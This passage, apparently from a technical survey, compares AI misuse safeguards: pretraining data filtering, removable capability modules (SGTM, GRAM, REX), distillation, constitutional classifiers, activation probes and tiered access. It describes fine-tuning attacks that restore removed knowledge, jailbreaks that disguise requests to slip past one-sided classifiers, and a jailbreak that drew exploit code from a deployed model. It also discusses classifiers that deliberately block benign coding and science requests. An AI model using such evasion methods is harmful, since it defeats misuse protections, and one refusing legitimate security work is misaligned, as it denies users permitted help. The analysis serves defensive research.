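| Glarou and Jaggi (filtering alone) | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Tokens needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model | 0.10 million |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Computation needed to match an unfiltered model on viral proteins | At most 1.4 billion |

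The outcome measure probably explains much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by learning their vocabulary, layout and stock phrases, which takes little text. But to answer a question about a particular virus, it has to learn the relevant fact. A model could therefore match the unfiltered one at predicting papers while still lacking many of the facts in them.

The stopping points also differ. Glarou and Jaggi's figure is the point at which the model caught up, while O'Brien and colleagues' figure is the length of their attack. Maiwald and colleagues blur this distinction when they estimate that reversing the biological-threat filter would cost less than $100. Their estimate is the price of a run of 305 million tokens, which had not yet restored the lost performance. It is useful mainly as evidence that a longer attack would be affordable.

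Model size and training matter as well. O'Brien and colleagues' models read 550 billion tokens in pretraining, and Glarou and Jaggi's largest read about 21 billion. As a share of pretraining, the two figures are about 0.06% and 0.0005%, which reduces the gap from 3,000-fold to roughly 110-fold. Medicine is also harder to keep out than the details of dangerous pathogens, which are concentrated in fewer documents. It comes up all over the web, so a filtered model still learns some of it. Finally, Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that restored each model fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues report one main learning rate for their attack.

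For these reasons, it makes sense to compare safeguards within a study but not to compare token counts between studies. In the studies that included both, document filtering withstood fine-tuning better than unlearning did, by margins ranging from slight to more than tenfold. Token filtering and DETER did even better on medicine. None of the studies supports the claim that filtering makes a model permanently safe to release, and computing power was not a serious obstacle in any of them. Filtering offers the most protection when an attacker can't easily obtain or write the missing text.

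The results don't show how well a filter would hold up in a frontier model. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining, but Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for proteins. Rathi and Radford also warn that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

### Knowledge and propensities

Developers also filter pretraining data to make models less toxic, but the results are less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, *Safety Pretraining* by Maini, Goyal and colleagues and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by Li, Chen and colleagues. Both found that models pretrained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts than unfiltered models, even after both kinds had safety training. Their explanation is that a model may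 need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to propensities but not to precise knowledge. A model can insult someone or agree to a harmful request using words it learned from harmless text, so deleting abusive pages doesn't remove that ability. An obscure fact about a virus appears in only a few documents, and a model that hasn't read them usually can't supply it.

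O'Brien and colleagues tested part of this idea on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on data filtered for harmful text and one on unfiltered data. After fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. It was also much more likely to comply when the prompt contained examples of harmful answers to imitate. Circuit breaking protected both models fairly well. The results fit the hypothesis, but they come from one pair of small models, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that large models behave the same way.

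Removing a subject from the pretraining data could also make it harder to train a model to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model filtered by token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model filtered by document removal refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

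Rathi and Radford think the first result differs from the findings on toxicity because it is easier for a model to detect words that were rare or absent in its training data than to judge whether familiar words are being used abusively. The drawback is that the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who removed several subjects might struggle to set different rules for each.

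Skills such as finding software flaws don't fall clearly on either side of this distinction, because they require knowledge that models also learn from ordinary programming text. None of these studies tested filtering cyberattack material out of the training data.

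## Separating a capability so that it can be left out

Filtering dangerous text out of the training data keeps the subject from everyone, including people with a legitimate need for it. A developer can instead train the model on that text but confine what it learns from it to a part of the network that can later be deleted.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any passage can change almost any weight. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these changes depending on the passage. In its simplest form, the update for weight j is

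θⱼ ← θⱼ − η mⱼ(x) ∂L(x)/∂θⱼ

where η is the step size, L(x) is the loss on passage x, and the mask mⱼ(x) is 1 if the passage may change that weight and 0 if it may not. The model still uses the whole network to read the passage, so the mask restricts only the learning.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small model that writes children's stories. They wanted to remove what it learned from stories about trees and forests, which made up a fifth of its training data. They added spare units to some layers and trained the model from scratch, steering the updates from tree stories towards those units. They then deleted the units and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. This worked better than filtering when only some of the tree stories were labelled.

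Another of their experiments suggests why. They trained a larger model so that, across most of its layers, learning to predict the word "California" could affect only one number in the activations. After training, that number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, related learning tends to collect there too, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

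### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). In their main test, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in each block of the network for the unwanted subject. They then sorted the training text into three groups.

| Training text | How the model reads it | Weights it can change |
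|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | With the whole network | Only the reserved ones |
| Confidently labelled as harmless | With the reserved weights set to zero | Only the others |
| Everything else | With the whole network | All |

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. The model can still work without them because it was already trained on harmless text with those weights absent. The original method blocked gradients at the activations of a few layers, which disrupted the rest of the training and let more knowledge of the unwanted subject into other weights.

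Labelling errors do less harm under SGTM than under filtering. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it as it would from any other text. Under SGTM, a missed document can also change any weight, but it mostly changes the reserved ones because they already specialise in the subject. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more, relative to their size, than English text did.

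They also measured how much knowledge leaked into the rest of the network. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same English text and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns fully from whatever the filter misses. With separation, leakage fell as models grew, although the largest model tested had only 64 million parameters.

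Roland and colleagues found a similar advantage for GRAM, their method of adding a removable module for each subject. When they trained a model with GRAM after removing half the labels, then switched off the modules, it predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the computation. A model trained with filtering instead matched one trained with 85%. The 60% figure may overstate how much knowledge of the subjects remained, because in small models much of the skill of predicting virology papers is probably just general command of language.

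### How well the deletion lasts

Shilov and colleagues next trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which deleted the biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives the share of ordinary training computation that an unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of article as well as the model trained with each method.

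| Subject of the articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 62% | 93% | 33% |
| General knowledge | 95% | 110% | 115% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because filtering freed computation for training on more general-knowledge text. SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept much more of the neighbouring sciences, but it made general training a little less efficient.

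To test tamper resistance, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on equal parts biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. A model edited with RMU got there in 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens. If the strictly filtered model stands in for one that never learned biology, the relearning cost ratios are

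RMU: 13 / 92 ≈ 0.14

SGTM: 92 / 92 = 1.0

By this measure, SGTM removed the subject, while RMU mostly suppressed it. The strictly filtered model is an imperfect baseline because it also lacks knowledge of medicine and chemistry and so has more to learn. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens, and using it as the baseline would make the ratios 0.15 for RMU and 1.08 for SGTM.

SGTM's result could also have come from its slightly weaker general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the SGTM model's. The SGTM model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. However, it improved faster at first, so some of its biology was probably only hidden. The test also measures how well a small model predicts encyclopaedia articles, which may be weak evidence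 of how well a large one could help with a biological weapon.

### Moving knowledge within a finished model

Gradient routing and SGTM have to start at the beginning of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to models that have already been pretrained. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small subnetworks called experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts to use. In Qwen3.5, one of the three models tested, each layer has 256 experts and the router picks eight.

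REX has four steps:

1. In each layer, the developer finds the eight experts that the model uses most disproportionately for hazardous text, adds a copy of each, and weakens the originals.
2. Further training lets hazardous text change only the new experts and ordinary text change only the old ones. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts, while the old ones gradually lose what they knew about it.
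3. The developer takes out the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to suppress what remains.
4. The developer puts the new experts back, carries out ordinary post-training on the whole model, and removes them again before release.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio in per cent. The lower four rows show accuracy after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions that exclude life sciences. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain term.

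| Model version | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9 | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| REX, new experts removed | 70.2 | 62.9 | 64.3 |
| REX, removal followed by RMU | 33.6 | 32.4 | 29.6 |
| REX, fine-tuned whole, then experts removed | 41.3 | 42.8 | 55.0 |
| REX, experts removed, then fine-tuned | 55.7 | 63.0 | 64.6 |
| RMU alone, fine-tuned | 60.8 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Gradient difference, fine-tuned | 77.4 | 82.2 | 83.0 |

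On Gemma 4, REX's 41.3% compares well with 60.8% for RMU and 77.4% for gradient difference. But this result depends on fine-tuning the model with the new experts in place, so that they can absorb anything related to the hazard. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so 55.7% is the better guide in their case. It corresponds to a recovered share of 0.49, compared with 0.64 for RMU, after training that contained no life-science material. Someone trying to restore the knowledge would use biology papers, which should work better.

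Deleting the new experts lowered Gemma's score by less than nine points from the original, and RMU accounted for most of the remaining drop. Jin and colleagues argue that the knowledge is in the new experts because putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But the same model scored 62.9% without them before the RMU step, so much of the knowledge must have been elsewhere. Putting the new experts back may partly give the model a way around RMU's scrambling. The new experts hold something specific, since removing the same number of randomly chosen experts from Intern-S2 left its score almost unchanged. REX is therefore best described as partial removal combined with suppression.

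### Copying a suppressed model into a fresh network

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. In the Korean experiment described earlier, the teacher had never learned Korean, but a developer wouldn't normally have such a model. Lee and colleagues therefore used a bilingual teacher whose Korean they had suppressed with ordinary unlearning.

The suppressed teacher still has Korean in its weights, but its outputs contain very little of it. A randomly initialised student trained only on those outputs can learn English but has almost nothing from which to learn Korean. When later trained on Korean, the student in the best cases learned it about as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

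Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

Here N is a set of random weights, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old network to replace. They then trained the damaged model to copy the undamaged one, usually until it had regained 95% of its performance on the material to keep. A larger α made the forgotten ability harder to relearn but required more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

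These results come from models with about 100 million parameters. On Gemma-2-2B, the method made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods balanced the two similarly. Lee and colleagues think they repaired this model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining.

The best results in the small models count as removal, because relearning the capability took about as much training as teaching it to a model that had never had it. But the developer achieves this by building a largely new network, which takes more than half the compute of pretraining the model again, so it would be misleading to call this training a capability out of a finished model. Settings that use less compute keep more of the old network and give only partial protection.

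The cost matters less to a developer who was going to distil anyway. Companies often train small models on the outputs of large ones because small models are cheaper to run, and suppressing a capability in the teacher first would add little to the cost. The student can still learn whatever the teacher's outputs reveal, so the unlearning has to keep the capability out of those outputs.

### Two versions from one training run

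If a developer keeps the removable part, one training run produces both a full version for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. On a company's own servers, software can switch the part on or off for each customer. For an open-weight release, the developer can delete it before publishing. If the two versions instead shared the same weights and differed only in their classifiers, a jailbreak of the public version could still reach the capability. A jailbreak can't recover knowledge that was stored only in the removed part, although a user could still supply that knowledge in the prompt.

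The full version also has to be good at the restricted subject, but strict isolation makes this hard. With SGTM's default settings, biology text could change only a small part of the network. Even before the deletion, the model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. Shilov and colleagues then reserved four times as many units and let biology text change some shared weights. This raised the full version's figure to 70%, but it also raised the reduced version's from 1% to 12%. Filtering gave about 5%, so the reduced version was now better at biology than a filtered model.

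Roland and colleagues designed GRAM so that developers can leave a capability out of a model. With four modules, one for each restricted subject, a single run replaced five training runs on filtered data. One of those five would exclude all the restricted subjects, and the other four would each include only one. GRAM used no more training computation than an ordinary model. Developers can also combine the modules, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions. Virology performance held steady when other modules were on, whereas low-rank adapters interfered with one another. Between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. With both methods, larger models fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subjects.

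The evidence on tampering is more limited. Roland and colleagues' main relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the capability. They also don't know whether the separation would survive post-training, though the REX results are somewhat encouraging. After fine-tuning, the full version of Gemma 4 scored 76.4% on WMDP-Bio, close to the 78.8% of the original model with the same fine-tuning, while the reduced version scored 41.3%.

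### Skills that share their machinery

Separation is harder when a dangerous skill relies on the same abilities as useful ones, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean split may then be impossible with any method. In a related test using children's stories on special topics, they found that letting text on a topic change the shared weights helped the model learn the topic, but also left more of that learning in place when the topic's module was off. When the text never changed the shared weights, the model reached 88% of the level of ordinary training on that topic with the module on and 69% with it off. When the text always changed them, the figures were 104% and 89%, and brief fine-tuning raised the 89% to 97%.

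Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment comes closest to a test on a skill. They tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. The best unlearning method left accuracy at 1.3% on the unwanted operations and 80% on the others, and distillation made the unwanted ones harder to relearn. This is encouraging because multiplication can be built from addition. But a model this small may learn the operations as separate patterns, and it can't derive one from the other by reasoning, as a frontier model could.

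Existing tests of cyberattack capability mostly measure knowledge. After fine-tuning, REX held WMDP-Cyber scores to between 27% and 34%, while lowering MMLU scores by less than two points. Before fine-tuning, the reduced Gemma 4 scored 53.6% on school mathematics problems, down from 71.4% for the original, which hints that cybersecurity and mathematics share some of the model's machinery. Most of the loss in mathematics later disappeared. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on academic papers and measured how well the model predicted such papers. Neither study tested whether a model could find a flaw in a real program.

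Even a perfect version of SGTM or GRAM would only match a model that had never seen the labelled text. If attack skill develops from ordinary programming skill, as the Claude Opus 5 results suggest, such a model could still acquire it. Absorption doesn't solve this. If the removable part absorbed the related programming skill, deleting that part would make the public version worse at coding, and if it didn't, much of the attack skill would remain.

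Separating only specialised exploit techniques seems more realistic. A module could hold them for approved security researchers, while all users kept the ability to find and repair flaws. This would help only if the last steps of an attack depend on specialised knowledge, which the comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 did not settle. A developer could test this by training a capable coding model with such a module, then giving it complete exploit and repair tasks with the module on and off.

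## Gates around a deployed model

The developers of the most capable closed models largely leave skills such as exploit writing in the weights, because ordinary programming requires the same abilities. They use gates to restrict the use of these skills. Some gates check the user's requests and the model's answers, while others depend on the user's identity or account history.

### From the request to the account

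An input classifier reads a request before the model responds and can block it. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains both kinds. Its researchers start with a "constitution", a list of plainly worded rules about what to allow and block. In chemistry, for example, the rules allow explanations of high-school material but not help with buying or purifying restricted substances. A language model without refusal training writes sample requests and answers, including some that the rules allow and some that they block. Other software rewords and translates these samples and adds known jailbreaks. The classifiers learn from the labelled samples. If a new danger appears, the researchers can change the rules and generate new samples without retraining the main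 model.

Output classifiers have to work quickly, because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. After each token, Anthropic's classifier estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the model once the estimate passes a threshold. The gate also depends on the surrounding software. In an early test, a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged harmful text, which made one attack look like a complete success until Sharma and colleagues found the cause.

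A probe is a much cheaper classifier that reads the main model's activations instead of the text. The model has already computed these while producing its answer, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use a linear probe, which calculates at each token

p = σ(w · ψₜ + b)

where ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. They smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word can't set off an alarm. For a model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. OpenAI also added classifiers that read activations to its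 defences for GPT-5.6.

When a classifier raises an alarm, the system can refuse to answer, or it can pass the request to a weaker model. This fallback makes false alarms less annoying, since the user still gets an answer. It only makes sense if the danger comes from capabilities the weaker model lacks, and the weaker model still needs safeguards for any dangerous capabilities it does have.

Classifiers cannot always distinguish legitimate requests from malicious ones, because a hired security tester and a criminal may send exactly the same request. Developers therefore verify some users' identities and assign them to access tiers with different permissions. A company might have to prove its identity, sign a statement about how it will use the model, and connect only from its own network.

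Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests that are each harmless on their own, so a developer has to keep records to detect it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The company says it doesn't train new models on this data, logs every time an employee looks at it, and deletes nearly all of it afterwards. Customers with confidential material still have to accept that Anthropic holds a copy for a month.

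Finally, developers can restrict or close an account. OpenAI also has a milder option. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained the model so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as high-risk. OpenAI also lets its monitoring software look at more context for these users, so that it can connect their requests across conversations.

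### What constitutional classifiers stop, and what they cost

Sharma and colleagues published results for two versions of their system. They built the first to be as hard to break as possible, and invited 405 people to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had to find a single method that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. This version also refused many harmless requests.

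The second version, which covered chemical weapons, was practical enough to use. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The version with these moderate increases had faced only automated attacks, so the 3,000 hours of human attacks are evidence about the stricter prototype. The Decoder reported that Anthropic put a version online in February 2025 for anyone to attack. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* acknowledges that its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses, found one universal jailbreak.

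The software developer Simon Willison criticised the original test for counting only universal jailbreaks, since a method that worked on some of the ten questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Participants did extract some harmful information. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice who wants to make a weapon needs reliable, detailed help with nearly every step and can't tell when an answer is wrong. That is a good argument for biology and chemistry, where the work has many steps, but a weaker one for cyberattacks, where a single working exploit can do serious damage.

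Cunningham and colleagues later found that attackers could get past the classifiers by disguising a request or an answer, because each classifier checked only one side of the conversation. Two of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. Other disguises might reduce accuracy less, so the researchers replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the request. It was harder to get past but cost 50% more to run.

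They then reduced the compute needed by splitting the screening into two stages. The first classifier uses little compute and screens every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a second classifier, which uses more compute and determines whether to block them. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe. For the exchanges it passes on, the system combines the two classifiers' scores with nearly equal weight. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than a pair of classifiers that both read the text.

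| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both reading text | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious jailbreak, defined as one that got useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. It took 30 hours to find and didn't work on all eight questions. The final system would add a little under 1% to the cost of running a model, assuming the older design still added about 24%.

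The improvement in cost is far larger than any plausible error, but the improvement in security is less certain. Testers found two, five and one serious jailbreaks in the systems in the last three rows, which is too few to rank them. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards as testing went on. Paid testers found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system in the third row, but experts working outside the bounty did, with much effort and automated tools, so a bounty with no winners mainly shows what its participants could do in the time they had.

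Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the table lists only 0.073% for a rebuilt version of the older design. Much of the reduction must therefore have come from better training and tuning of the classifiers rather than from the two-stage design. The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. Cunningham and colleagues measured its rate in December 2025 by running it silently alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure doesn't reflect how users would react to refusals.

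### Why most alarms are false

Refusal rates this small still matter because so few requests are malicious. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, and 1 in 100,000 is malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the benign ones:

malicious requests = 100,000,000 / 100,000 = 1,000

true alarms = 0.99 × 1,000 = 990

false alarms = 0.005 × 99,999,000 ≈ 500,000

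The classifier is right about more than 99% of requests, but only about 1 in 506 of its alarms is genuine. Making it catch every malicious request would add just ten genuine alarms. To make the alarms more trustworthy, the developer has to reduce the share of benign requests that the classifier flags.

A second classifier can remove most of the first one's false positives. Suppose the first classifier takes little compute and flags 99.5% of malicious requests and 5% of benign ones. The second takes more compute but examines only the flagged requests. It confirms 99.5% of the malicious ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the benign ones.

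| Invented figures | One expensive classifier | Cheap first stage | Expensive second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests examined | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Malicious requests flagged | 990 | 995 | 990 |
| Benign requests flagged | 500,000 | 5,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Genuine share of alarms | 0.2% | 0.02% | 1.9% |

The two stages together catch as many malicious requests as the single classifier, with a tenth of the false alarms. They also use much less compute. If the second-stage classifier uses one unit per request and the first-stage classifier a hundredth of a unit, the total falls from 100 million units to 6 million. The first stage's 5 million mistakes are acceptable because users never notice them. These proportions are invented but close to those in Anthropic's final system, whose probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

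The 1% is the weak point of this calculation, because the benign requests that reach the second stage are the ones that look dangerous, such as a virologist's question about a pathogen, and are therefore the hardest to clear. If the expensive classifier wrongly confirmed 10% of them, the system would again produce 500,000 false alarms, and its only advantage would be its lower cost. False alarms also affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

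A developer's response to an alarm should depend on how likely the alarm is to be genuine. Sending 500,000 benign requests to a weaker model would be a nuisance, but having people review them at two minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, and closing the accounts that sent them would be unreasonable. If false alarms were independent, a user who sent 200 harmless requests a month would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one that month with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and about a 10% chance with a rate of 0.05%.

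Repeated alarms from one account are much more informative than a single alarm. Someone who needs 20 dangerous answers and faces a 99% chance of detection each time will set off almost 20 alarms, enough to justify reviewing the account. A universal jailbreak prevents these alarms because it gets all 20 requests past detection. This is partly why developers worry much more about universal jailbreaks than about occasional misses.

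### One model, two products: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a single model under two names at the same price. Claude Fable 5 had classifiers around it and was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards lifted and was available to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and providers of important infrastructure. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. Removable modules would also let a developer give each group different capabilities, but gates do this without changing how the developer trains the model.

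Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and large-scale attempts to distil the model into a competing one. When they flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the system told the user. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of biology and chemistry questions about weapons. With Fable, it diverted most requests on these subjects because it was no longer sure that blocking only those questions was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models had done better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for the task.

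Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of the flagged requests were harmless. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of requests that the earlier system refused, because it counts sessions rather than requests. If a session contained 50 requests and the alarms were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.1% of requests. Biologists would encounter the fallback far more often than people drafting contracts, who might never see it.

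At launch, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on Anthropic's offensive cyber tests, though these tests didn't include attempts to evade the classifiers. An outside partner found that Fable complied with none of its single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief period of testing.

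#### The withdrawal

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both products. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

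The order required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's access tiers could separate approved partners from the public, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both products down for all users.

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block new techniques. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

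#### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor because it gave attackers nothing that wasn't already available. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. At least eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic says the classifiers blocked such harmless work because of a "safety margin". It sets them to block requests that are probably benign as well as those that are clearly dangerous, and it made this margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can therefore get some requests within the margin past the classifiers without reaching anything harmful. Anthropic believes every jailbreak of Fable reported by the end of June was of this kind. The company adds that researchers at the US government's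 Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". FAR.AI's July tests, described earlier, also placed Fable 5 among the two hardest models to jailbreak.

There are reasons to take the report more seriously. By Willison's standard, a partial jailbreak counts as a failure even if it doesn't generalise, and this one got the model to produce an exploit demonstration, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that these particular results were harmless, but it doesn't rule out that someone could have extended the technique to tasks that only Fable could perform. The government also kept the model off the market for more than two weeks, even though its own testers thought highly of the safeguards.

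The episode also supports people who think the gates are too tight. If small models can do the blocked work, blocking it in Fable protects nobody directly and hinders programmers looking for flaws in their own code. Security professionals were already unhappy about this. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates in leading models from several companies. A margin is justified only if it keeps attackers away from the dangerous abilities behind it. Outside testers' results suggest that Fable's margin helped, but no published test compares Fable with and without it.

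Part of the trouble was that the government and the company had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it lets the user do beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. Such a scale would have been useful in June, but the companies drafting it also sell or host these models, so governments will want to check the scores themselves.

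### OpenAI's restricted cyber access

OpenAI relies more heavily on separate models and on the refusals it trains into them. Its access programme for security work, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. In August, OpenAI gave Blue members GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer classifiers that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained for security research and that refuse much less often. Approved individuals and organisations can join either tier. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use and requires legal statements about their purpose. Since September, individual members have also needed hardware security keys, which are physical devices that make it harder to take over an account.

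OpenAI measured how often each version completed requests for advanced cyber work, such as combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer classifiers made almost no difference in this test, because the model itself refused nearly all of these plain requests. The classifiers are still useful against jailbreaks, since without outer defences GPT-5.6 Sol complied with many of the cyber jailbreak prompts in the OpenAI tests described earlier. A dishonest member of Daybreak Blue would therefore face a model with fairly weak defences, and OpenAI would have to rely heavily on its identity checks and monitoring.

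The table measures whether a model agrees to a request, not how well it can carry it out. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on the harder ExploitBench under that test's standard limit of 300 turns. So the jump from 2% to 95% mostly reflects a change in what the model agrees to do. The public model already had much of the underlying ability, which refusals and classifiers hold back.

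#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra because of its cyber abilities. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. With the permissions of Daybreak Blue, it scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent vulnerabilities. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

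The public version refuses most work of this kind, which includes writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers received the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue. This gate is narrower than Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5, which lets anyone search source code for flaws but blocks requests to exploit them. Both developers decided that ordinary users should not be able to prove that a flaw is exploitable, although defenders also need that proof to decide what to repair first.

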